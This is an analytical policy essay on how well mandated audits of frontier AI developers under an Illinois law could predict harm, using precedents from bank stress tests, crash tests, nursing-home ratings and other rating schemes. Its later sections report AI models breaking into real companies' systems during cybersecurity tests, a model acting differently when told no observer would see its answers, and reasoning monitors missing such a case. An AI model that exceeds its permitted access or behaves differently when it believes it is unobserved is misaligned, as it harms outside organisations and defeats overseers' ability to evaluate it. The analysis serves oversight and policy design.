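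The information examiners add is easiest to see in banks' accounts. After an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30% chance of revising its reported equity downwards and a 2% chance of revising it upwards. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, also reports that examiners add non-public insight and that on-site visits make their ratings more informative.

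*Failing Banks* (2025), by the same three economists, covers the years from 1863 to 2024 and finds that simple figures from public accounts predict failure very well. If an examiner's rating is out of date, an outsider can look at the bank's latest quarterly accounts. No AI developer publishes standard quarterly figures on catastrophic risk that a reader could use in the same way.

### Stress tests that informed, misled and then became routine

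A bank stress test estimates how much money a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and whether it would have enough capital left. Regulators began publishing the results for individual banks during the financial crisis. AI developers run safety tests for a similar purpose, to learn what would happen under conditions that haven't occurred yet.

The first big American stress test, in 2009, covered the 19 largest bank holding companies. Each bank estimated its own losses, then supervisors challenged the estimates, asked for more confidential data and made their own final projections. They found ten of the banks short of capital, by $75 billion in total.

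Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, used share prices to test whether investors learned anything from the stress test. Investors had mostly worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Shares in the banks with shortfalls rose when the results came out, probably because analysts had expected a larger total shortfall, of $100 billion to $200 billion. Once the researchers adjusted for what investors already expected of each bank, larger shortfalls went with worse share price reactions.

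So investors would have learned little from a plain pass or fail, and the amount was the useful part. Peristiani and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, point to three differences from ordinary examinations. Supervisors tested all the banks at the same time under the same assumptions, they looked two years ahead, and they published their methods as well as the results. But as in the study of PCAOB inspections, share prices measure how much investors trusted the results, not whether the results were accurate.

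In July 2010 regulators passed Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland in the European stress tests, but by late November both were waiting for bailouts, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010). One weakness was that the test assumed no losses on most of the government bonds that banks held, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011). Europe was in a government debt crisis at the time.

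Regulators tried again in 2011 with 91 banks. Eight failed, and their combined shortfall was €2.5 billion. The European Court of Auditors (2014) later listed some of the banks that had passed:

| Bank | Result in July 2011 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Dexia (Belgium, France and Luxembourg) | Ranked 13th safest of 91 | Restructured in October 2011, with state guarantees of up to €90 billion |
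| Bankia (Spain) | Capital of 5.4% under stress, just above the 5% pass mark | Nationalised in May 2012 and asked for €19 billion |
| SNS Bank (Netherlands) | Capital of 7% under stress | Nationalised in early 2013 |

The banks had calculated the results themselves. National supervisors checked them first, and then a 15-person team at the European Banking Authority had four months to check the data for consistency, without direct access to the banks. Nobody assessed whether the banks' loans were worth what the banks said. After its rescue, Bankia changed its 2011 result from a profit of €309 million to a loss of €4.3 billion, so the starting figures for its stress test were badly wrong.

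The test also measured capital in a way that banks could game. Regulators compared a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets, which count supposedly safe assets at less than their full value, or at nothing. Take an imaginary bank with €80 billion in government bonds weighted at 0%, €20 billion in company loans weighted at 100%, and €2 billion in capital:

capital ratio = 2 / (0 × 80 + 1 × 20) = 10%

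That is double the pass mark, but the bank has only €2 billion of capital against €100 billion of assets, and a 2.5% fall in the value of its bonds would wipe out that capital. It could raise its ratio further by selling company loans and buying more government bonds, without becoming any safer.

Dexia's risky government bonds made up almost a third of its balance sheet. In *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, Acharya, Engle and Pierret (2014) found that the average risk weights in the 2011 test were unrelated to the volatility of the banks' shares over the next six months. When they measured capital against total assets instead, the ranking of banks came much closer to one based on market prices. They had helped develop that market-based ranking, so they weren't neutral judges of it, but the rescues support their criticism.

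Acharya and colleagues also suggest a political reason for the easy passes. The American government had announced in advance that it would supply capital to any bank that fell short and couldn't raise it privately. The Europeans had no comparable plan, so failing many banks might have started a panic. A government that tested AI models without a plan for dealing with a dangerous one could be similarly reluctant to find one.

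Later American tests raised the opposite concern, that their results had become too predictable. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared the losses that the Federal Reserve projected for the same 18 banks from year to year. The correlation was 0.96 between 2012 and 2013 and 0.99 between 2013 and 2014. In 2014 the Federal Reserve used two bad scenarios, each defined by 252 numbers, but for most banks the losses in one were close to a fixed multiple of the losses in the other. Share prices did not react significantly to the 2014 results.

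Some of that predictability only reflects size, because a huge bank has larger losses than a small one every year. When Glasserman and Tangirala used losses as a percentage of loans, the correlations across all banks and types of loan were lower but still rose, from 0.58 to 0.74. A predictable result can also be accurate, because a good test should give the same result if a bank's risk hasn't changed since last year.

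The greater worry is that banks learn to pass a familiar test and move their risks to places it doesn't cover. Glasserman and Tangirala warn of this but don't show that it happened. But Federal Reserve economists Guerrieri and Modugno (2021) found that investors still treated the later American results as a signal of banks' resilience, and the ECB (2022) described a consensus that publishing stress test results generally gives markets new information.

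### Audits of internal controls

The closest precedent for the Illinois audit is probably a requirement in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which also created the PCAOB. Larger listed companies must hire an outside auditor to give an opinion on their internal controls over financial reporting, the checks meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. If the auditor finds a serious flaw, known as a material weakness, the opinion must be adverse.

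In *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (2017), Dain Donelson, Matthew Ege and John McInnis tested whether those opinions warned of fraud. Companies with an adverse opinion were significantly more likely to have a fraud discovered later. The link came mainly from company-wide weaknesses, such as a poor attitude to honest reporting among senior managers, rather than from faults in a single process, such as recording inventory.

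That result is encouraging for Illinois, where the auditor must assess whether the senior people in charge have real authority. It suggests that a finding about a company's leadership can be more valuable, though harder to verify, than a list of missing forms.

Because fraud is rare, though, most adverse opinions are false alarms if readers treat them as accusations. If 1% of companies were hiding a fraud and an adverse opinion tripled the chance, 97 of every 100 companies with an adverse opinion would still be honest. (Those figures are only illustrative.)

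In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that had to correct their published accounts because of errors that resulted from weak controls. These companies therefore had material weaknesses when they published the wrong figures, but only about a third had reported them at the time, and the share fell over the years.

The control reports did not disclose the weaknesses at roughly two thirds of these companies. We can't tell from this how often the reports miss weaknesses in general, because the sample leaves out companies whose errors never came to light. Reports were more likely to disclose weaknesses when the auditor had put in more effort, and less likely when the company needed to raise money from outside investors.

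Brian Croteau, then a senior accountant at the Securities and Exchange Commission, similarly complained in 2013 that it was surprisingly rare for managers to identify a material weakness unless there had already been a material error in the accounts. A control report is supposed to warn that something could go wrong, so it is of little use if it identifies weaknesses only after an error.

Companies may have had good reason not to report weaknesses. In a follow-up study, *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu found no sign that companies were punished more for failing to report a weakness. Lawsuits and the departure of managers and auditors were more common at companies that had reported one before correcting their accounts. Lawyers could point to the earlier report as evidence that managers knew about the problem. An AI developer that reads a frank draft from its auditor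 will probably also see that the report could be used against it.

### Crash tests and driver deaths

The best results come from crash-test ratings of cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, crashes new models into barriers and measures the forces on dummies and the damage to the passenger compartment. It rates each model good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Federal records of fatal crashes then show how many drivers died in each model.

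In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (2011), Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared the institute's side-impact ratings with deaths in cars struck on the driver's side. They adjusted for differences between drivers and between vehicles, such as vehicle weight.

| Side-impact rating | Driver's risk of death compared with a car rated poor |
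|---|---|
| Good | 70% lower |
| Acceptable | 64% lower |
| Marginal | 49% lower |

The risk falls with each step up in the rating, as it should if the test measures the right thing. The institute's research found that in frontal crashes, drivers of cars rated good were 46% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The institute was checking its own test in both cases, but its data on deaths came from government records. Its funders also lose money if a bad test leads people to buy dangerous cars.

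Rating a car's crash safety is easier than rating an AI company because the test can stage the harm, and the physics of a crash don't change when a carmaker learns the test procedure. Thousands of people also die in car crashes every year, so researchers can find out fairly soon whether cars with better ratings are safer in real crashes.

Some carmakers evidently still reinforced only the side of the car they knew the institute would test. In 2012 the institute introduced a harder frontal test in which only the outer edge of the car, on the driver's side, hits the barrier. Many manufacturers strengthened their designs in response. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had a good rating in the driver's-side test. Only one performed well enough for a good rating.

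This kind of gaming is less harmful than what European banks did, because gaming does less damage when the test closely resembles the harm. A carmaker that strengthens the driver's side to pass a realistic crash test does protect drivers, but a bank that buys bonds with a zero risk weight may only look safer.

The institute responded with a passenger-side test. It also replaced its side-impact test in 2021, after nearly every new car had begun earning a good rating in the old one. The new test used a heavier, faster barrier, and only one of the first 20 small SUVs tested got a good rating. A test that every product passes can't help anyone choose between them, even if it was excellent when most of them failed.

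### Nursing homes that counted their own staff

The American government has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since 2008. The system is useful here because it combines inspectors' findings with information from the homes themselves. State inspectors visit unannounced about once a year. The homes reported their own staffing levels until 2018, and they still report much of the data on residents' health, such as how many have a bad fall.

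Under the original rules, a home started with the stars it earned at inspection. It could gain a star for high staffing and another for good health data, or lose a star for bad results on either. A home with three stars from inspectors could therefore reach the maximum of five because of figures it had supplied itself.

The New York Times reported in 2014 that nearly two thirds of more than 50 nursing homes on a federal watch list for poor quality had four or five stars for their staffing and health data. It is hard to believe that most of these homes had plenty of staff who gave bad care, though a few may have.

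Two later comparisons measured the exaggeration more directly. The first became possible in 2018, when the government began calculating staffing from payroll records, which are harder to falsify because homes use them to pay people. Kaiser Health News compared the new figures with the old ones for more than 14,000 homes. Seven in ten had lower staffing than they had reported, and the average drop was 12%.

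The old form covered only the two weeks before an inspection. In *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (2019), Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski found from the payroll data that homes had more staff around inspections than at other times. Some homes could therefore have filled in the old form truthfully and still given a false picture of their staffing for the rest of the year.

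Prachi Sanghavi, Shengyuan Pan and Daryl Caudry made the second comparison in *Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls* (2020). They used hospital bills to identify 150,828 falls that had seriously injured nursing-home residents, and found that the homes had reported 57.5% of them. A home that reported every fall could therefore look worse than a more dangerous home that reported only half.

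Even so, the stars have some value. In *Do Report Cards Predict Future Quality?* (2019), Portia Cornell and colleagues compared patients who ended up in differently rated homes because of where they lived, which reduces the risk that healthier people had chosen better homes. Patients who went to higher-rated homes did better, and more of them survived. A partly inflated rating can still be informative if good homes score higher than bad ones on average.

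An AI auditor could likewise look for records that the company keeps for another purpose and would find hard to falsify. For instance, if a developer reports that six people spent two months testing a model for dangerous abilities, the auditor could compare that claim with records of who was working on what and how much computing power the tests used.

### Restaurant grades and a result that didn't last

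In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in their windows. Government inspectors assigned the grades. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

This became one of the best-known arguments for making companies publish information about themselves, because a simple, cheap label had apparently kept people out of hospital.

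Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the question in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They used more hospital data and new data on illnesses that doctors must report, and found that the evidence did not support attributing the 20% drop to the grades. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades appeared, and the later return to normal illness levels was mistaken for an effect of the grades.

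If a county normally has 100 admissions a year, an outbreak raises the number to 130, and the next year there are 104, comparing the last two years will show a 20% fall whether or not the county posted grades in restaurant windows. Ho and his colleagues confirmed this explanation by applying the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, and finding the same "effect" there.

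Anyone who tries to measure the effect of the Illinois reports could make the same mistake. Legislators often act after something alarming has happened, and the following years tend to be calmer even if the law has no effect.

The evidence is mixed on the separate question of whether a restaurant's score predicts illness among its own customers. A 1989 study of Seattle and the surrounding county, led by Kathleen Irwin, found that restaurants with poor scores were about five times as likely to have an outbreak. But Timothy Jones and colleagues, in *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (2004), analysed more than 160,000 inspections in Tennessee and found that restaurants with outbreaks had much the same average scores as those without.

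Part of the problem may be that an inspector sees a kitchen on one day and marks it down for many things, only some of which make people ill. Grades can also fail to distinguish between restaurants. Ho's earlier article, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), reports that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and that scores in New York clustered just inside the cutoff for an A. When a small difference in score decides which grade a restaurant has to post in its window, inspectors may find it easier to be generous than to argue with the owner.

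### Mine safety and the same facts in a new place

In the last case, companies had to report safety information that was already public. American mine inspectors were already publishing every mine's safety violations in an online database when Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act in 2010. The Act, passed a few months after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people, required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports.

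*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett, 2017) compared mines owned by those companies with other mines. After the rule, citations for violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Output per worker fell by 0.9%, which suggests the companies accepted slightly slower work in return for more safety.

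Mines report their own injuries, so under-reporting could explain some of that fall. But citations, which government inspectors issue, fell by a similar amount. The researchers think the rule worked by drawing investors' attention to the records, which they could have found before but mostly hadn't looked for.

The Illinois reports could have a similar effect even if they contained little that was new to experts. But under the law, developers publish them on their own websites, not in their financial filings. Investors in a large AI company may read a report there anyway, though the mining study shows that publishing facts doesn't guarantee that people with influence will notice them.

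### A useful warning can look like a bad prediction

The mining study found that a report can change behaviour without predicting anything. A report can also predict failures without changing behaviour, and if it does both, the change in behaviour can hide how good the predictions were. Suppose examiners give 100 banks the worst rating, and 40 of them would fail without intervention. Supervisors step in and save 20. A researcher who later counts the failures will find that only 20% of these banks failed, and will underrate the examiners' predictions because supervisors acted on them.

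If a report prompted an AI developer to fix a dangerous flaw, it would be valuable, but readers would find it hard to tell from a false alarm because the predicted accident never happened. Evaluators could avoid this problem by checking findings against something that happens before the harm. The Gujarat back-checks did this by measuring pollution soon after the auditors had, before plants had much time to respond.

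Good conduct after publication doesn't prove that a report is accurate, either. Mining companies responded to records that were probably right, but a company could respond just as strongly to a flawed score, as European banks arguably did when they bought government bonds that regulators treated as riskless.

### What the better predictors had in common

The table gives the two kinds of stress test separately, because they turned out so differently.

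| Report | Who produced the key data | What researchers compared it with | Did it predict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examination ratings | Government examiners, partly from banks' records | Bank failures | Yes, for about a year; less well after that |
| US stress test, 2009 | Banks, then supervisors made their own projections | Share prices | It gave investors news; the comparison didn't test the projected losses |
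| European stress tests, 2010 and 2011 | Banks, with limited outside checks | Rescues and share volatility | Poorly |
| Internal-control audits | Auditors hired by the company | Fraud and corrected accounts | Partly; about two thirds of the weak companies studied had reported nothing |
| Crash tests | An institute funded by insurers | Driver deaths | Yes |
| Nursing-home stars | Inspectors for one part; homes for much of the rest | Payrolls, hospital bills and patients' survival | Partly; homes exaggerated what they reported themselves |
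| Restaurant grades | Government inspectors | Food poisoning | Mixed |
| Mine-safety disclosure | Government inspectors and mines | Later citations and injuries | Not tested, but conduct improved |

Crash tests and fresh bank examinations predicted later harm best. In both, the people who decided the score didn't depend on the rated company for their next job, they applied one scale to everyone, and they examined something close to the eventual harm. For example, a bank with little capital and many bad loans is already part of the way to failure. The European stress tests did worst, because banks did their own calculations and the measure of safety was faulty.

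Independence alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a report predict failures. Restaurant inspectors work for the government and look at the kitchen themselves, but their scores predicted outbreaks in one study and not in another. Company-paid auditors can still be useful, since their adverse opinions on internal controls gave some warning of fraud. The Illinois audit most closely resembles those company-paid audits, so we might expect it to catch some bad companies and miss many others.

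These cases can't prove a rule. If seven cases are sorted into successes and failures, a feature assigned to each by coin toss will match the outcome in at least six of them about 6% of the time. With ten unrelated features, the chance that at least one fits that well is 48%. At least ten features might matter here, from who pays to how often the test changes.

The cases aren't a random sample, either. Researchers study ratings where they can get data on both scores and failures, which favours industries where failures are common. Several of these studies are also well known because their results were striking, but striking results can be wrong, and the restaurant study's error went uncorrected for 16 years.

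## Reporting on rare disasters and fast-changing models

Drivers die and banks fail every year, so researchers could check crash tests and bank ratings against later harm. As far as anyone knows, no frontier developer has caused a catastrophe of the size the Illinois Act covers. AI models also change much faster than cars or banks.

### Fifty years without a catastrophe

Suppose ten developers operate for five years without a catastrophe, which makes 50 developer-years. If every developer has the same yearly risk *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of that clean record is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. To find the highest risk that would still leave a 5% chance of it, solve:

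(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 5.8%

Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the 95% upper bound on a risk is about 3/*n* after *n* trials without an event. Here that is 3/50, or 6% per developer per year. At that level of risk, ten developers would have a 46% chance of at least one catastrophe in any given year. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or three decades for ten developers, and most of that data would come from models no longer in use.

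So nobody can judge the reports by waiting for catastrophes. The invented figures from earlier were a yearly risk of 3% for developers with poor controls and 1% for those with sound ones. At those rates, there is a 36% chance of no catastrophe over 25 developer-years in each group. If a catastrophe does happen, there is about a one in four chance that it happens at a developer with sound controls.

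### Break-ins during safety tests

Near misses, events that could have done serious harm but didn't, are more common than disasters and might show sooner whether a report was any good. At least four developers had near misses in 2026, when their models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the first cases became known. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding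 with Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity.

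In May, Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three companies during a test that Irregular ran. Google says the model mistook the sites for part of the exercise and stopped each time. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), Google didn't disclose the episode until the Wall Street Journal approached the company, because Google didn't consider it misalignment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing.

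If an auditor had asked Anthropic in June 2026 for a list of incidents, the company could have given a truthful list without these, because it hadn't looked for them. To find them, the auditor would have had to ask which test environments could reach the internet, and then check.

State law probably wouldn't have led to their disclosure either. In Illinois, a "critical safety incident" generally requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's law, SB 53, also has a reporting threshold, and Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the Hugging Face incident didn't meet it. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the incident, according to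 Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

Even if an incident qualifies in Illinois, the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about it in a yearly report, the first of which is due by January 1, 2029. Readers won't be able to tell from that report whether a developer with a clean audit had an incident soon afterwards.

### Why incident counts mislead

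A company's published total depends on three things:

published incidents = actual incidents × share found × share published

Suppose one developer has 5 incidents, finds 80% of them and publishes everything it finds. Another has 20, finds 20% and publishes a quarter of those. The public sees 4 incidents at the first company and 1 at the second, although the second had four times as many. Something similar happened to Google's reputation. Until September, Google was one of the only AI labs that hadn't disclosed a security lapse, as Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, but the Gemini break-ins had taken place in May.

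It isn't obvious what to count as an incident. Anthropic reported four incidents, but they involved seven test runs, because one model attacked the same company in four separate runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, not included in the four, which the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of a Claude model. Google's case could be counted as one incident or three. The contractor Irregular worked on the Anthropic and Google tests, and Bot Mutiny cites a report linking Irregular to similar incidents at Meta and OpenAI. Some of these cases may therefore reflect one contractor's mistakes more than differences between developers.

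Turning the counts into rates doesn't fix this. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The wider search covered 481 million transcripts, which included seven bad runs, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mostly because Anthropic added a huge number of transcripts where a break-in was unlikely.

How well a company searches for incidents is more informative than how many it finds. Anthropic's wider scan found all four of the incidents the company already knew about. If the scan caught only half of all such incidents, it would have had a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four, so it probably catches more than half. But the people who designed the scan knew about those four, and an incident of a different kind might be harder to spot.

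A falling incident count can also be a bad sign, because training a model not to repeat an embarrassing act may stop the behaviour without fixing its cause. METR has proposed that outsiders analysing a developer's internal incidents ask whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

The first description of an incident may also be too mild. In July, Anthropic said its three cases were closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had shown biased reasoning about whether their targets were real. A report published in August would have included the milder account.

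### A tenfold change between annual reports

METR measures AI progress partly by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes about half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on largely software tasks. Over a year, that gives:

2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

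If the trend continues, the models on sale just before the next annual report will handle tasks about ten times as long as the models covered in the last report could. An audit is also already out of date when it is published. If the auditor stops collecting evidence in December and takes three months to write the report, and the developer takes another month to publish it, the evidence is four months old on publication and 16 months old when the next report replaces it.

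| Age of the evidence | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth if doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 16 months | 22 times | 4.9 times |

The last column uses the slower trend that METR found for 2019 to 2025. The newer figure looks fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong user's reanalysis of METR's data, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. A 10% error in the doubling time would change the yearly growth from tenfold to between 8 and 13 times. The time horizons of individual models are much less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

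Even specialists have trouble keeping up. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative, because a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. (Her January guess may not have been so bad. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, though on a newer and harder set of tasks.)

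A model that can complete tasks ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as risky, since safeguards improve too. But bank examiners' ratings lost accuracy within a year, and few banks change as much in that time as frontier AI models do.

### Periodic, event-triggered and continuous review

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to combine three kinds of review. They also think auditors should state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings should expire automatically when those assumptions stop being true.

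| Kind of review | Best suited to | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic, such as a yearly audit | Governance and safety culture | Whatever changes between visits |
| Event-triggered, such as after a release or an incident | New models and known failures | Gradual change, and incidents nobody notices |
| Continuous, mostly automated | Changes in a model's behaviour or settings | Problems the monitors don't recognise |

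Illinois already requires an event-triggered report, in which a large developer summarises its risk assessments when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. But the developer writes the summary and describes in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. At METR's rate, twelve monthly improvements of about 21% compound to a tenfold change over a year, and a developer could argue that none of the twelve was substantial.

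Continuous review avoids that problem, but automated monitors can fail in ways a person might not. When Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on its break-ins, those that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Claude Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

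People can also do the monitoring. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it wants the outside evaluators it embeds to report incidents and track how much of its research is done by AI. This should help outsiders learn of problems sooner, but the public will benefit only if the evaluators can also publish quickly.

California legislators may try something between yearly and continuous review. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported on December 7 that a new bill would require monthly, independently verified safety reports from the five fastest-moving labs. At METR's rate, growth over a month is only about 1.2 times, so outdated reports would be a much smaller problem. But verifiers would have little time to investigate and could easily end up just checking that each report resembled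 the previous month's.

### Models below the computing threshold

Some models may fall outside the Illinois reports because of the Act's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations than that.

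Whether the law misses those models depends on what each count includes. The Illinois General Assembly's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) or other material modifications. Kaplan's article is mostly about pretraining, the first stage, so his figure might have excluded later stages. But backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes them. The two counts therefore seem to cover roughly the same work, and most of those Claude models probably fall below the threshold.

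It is unclear how Anthropic counts a model built from an earlier one. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model, 2 × 10²⁵ to turn it into a first product and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve that product. No single stage reaches the threshold, but the Act appears to add them up, and the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds it.

Anthropic would still need an audit if it had trained at least one model above the threshold and met the revenue test. A commenter replying to backslashN's post points out that Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out that the largest Claude models exceed the threshold. But the framework and the risk summaries have to cover only frontier models, so an auditor could do everything the Act requires without asking about most of the Claude models on sale. The commenter guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 fall below the threshold. If so, two of the four models involved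 in Anthropic's break-ins wouldn't count as frontier models, and the Act only encourages developers to report critical incidents involving non-frontier models.

The audits don't start until 2028, and developers may be using much more computing power by then. But Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, which means increasingly strong models will fall below a fixed threshold. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

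### Tests that a model may recognise

Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI model may judge, rightly or wrongly, whether it is being tested and act differently as a result.

Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5 gives some evidence of this. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In follow-up questions, it more readily acknowledged possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answers. It is difficult to audit a model whose answers change depending on whether it is told that outsiders will see them.

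Anthropic then built a simulated version of the episode. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better in the real world. A model might also behave well because it recognises a safety test, then behave worse in use. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the test score alone, and Anthropic was cautious about how far its results apply outside the simulation.

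Anthropic's ordinary testing before release had not shown that the models would behave this badly. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one, but it expects that other gaps remain. An Illinois auditor could truthfully confirm that a company had run every test in its framework, yet readers would learn little about what the model does when it thinks nobody is testing it.

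### What a yearly audit can still cover

Supporters of annual audits can reply that much of what goes wrong at AI companies has little to do with the latest model. The 2026 break-ins support this argument. Anthropic said that checking every route to the internet before the tests began, or watching the logs in real time, would have helped it find the problem sooner. An auditor could examine both practices without knowing anything about Claude's abilities.

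Organisational faults also tend to last. Some of the tests had unintended internet access as early as January, and nobody noticed until July. A single check on a random day of the year has about a 50% chance of falling during a six-month fault, and about a 92% chance for an 11-month fault like the missing bioweapons filters at Anthropic. For a flaw in a model that the company replaces after a month, the chance is only about 8%. Singer and colleagues (2026) expect incidents like the break-ins to become more frequent and more serious in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, so an auditor who checks how a company finds and handles them will probably have plenty to examine.

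Governance can change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy in just over four months in 2026. But a control can also become inadequate without changing. A rule that one engineer must read everything an AI agent did may work well when the agent does an hour's worth of human work, and fail when it does a month's worth. A yearly audit could confirm in both cases that the engineer had signed the form, and miss that the review no longer worked.

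## A report design that would carry information

An auditor could find out whether that review still works by asking how many of the agent's mistakes the engineer caught. SB 315, the Illinois Act, allows an auditor to ask this but doesn't require it. It also allows but doesn't require most of the eight features below, each of which addresses one way a report can fail its readers.

| Feature | Failure it guards against | Evidence for it | Under SB 315 |
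|---|---|---|---|
| The same questions for every developer | Each company is measured only against its own promises | ESG raters disagreed mostly because they measured the same things differently | Allowed |
| A risk finding beside the compliance finding | A company passes by following weak rules | Labour auditors visited the Rana Plaza factories without checking the structure | Allowed |
| A table of evidence seen, published and withheld | Readers mistake a light review for a thorough one | METR's 2026 reviews ranged from reading one report to eleven weeks of work at a company | Partly required |
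| A statement of which conclusions rest on redacted evidence | Readers don't know what they are taking on trust | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative | Allowed |
| Samples chosen by the auditor, and back-checks | The company supplies flattering records, or the auditor is lenient | A package that included back-checks made auditors in Gujarat far more honest | Samples allowed; the developer can block back-checks |
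| Recorded dissent | A split verdict looks unanimous | METR's team did not all agree on its main estimate for Anthropic | Allowed |
| Conditions under which the report lapses | Readers rely on old findings | Bank examiners' ratings lost their advantage within a year | Allowed |
| Forecasts that someone can score later | Nobody can tell good auditors from bad ones | Catastrophes are too rare to judge auditors by | Allowed |

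A developer chooses its own auditor, so it can pick one who leaves out anything the Act allows but doesn't require. But the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". If enough auditors adopted these features, the Attorney General might treat them as best practice, and Illinois wouldn't have to amend the law. Back-checks would still be a problem, because a developer can refuse to let anyone test its models and can restrict note-taking, which leaves a second team with little to check.

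### How the features would work

A fixed question has to specify a topic, a quantity and a source. If an auditor asks whether a developer monitors its AI agents, the developer can answer by describing its policy. If the auditor asks what share of last quarter's agent sessions the monitor covered, counted from computing bills, the answer is a number that readers can compare. "We haven't measured this" should be an acceptable answer, but the auditor should publish it. Once every developer does well on a question, someone outside the companies should replace it, as the crash testers did with their side-impact test.

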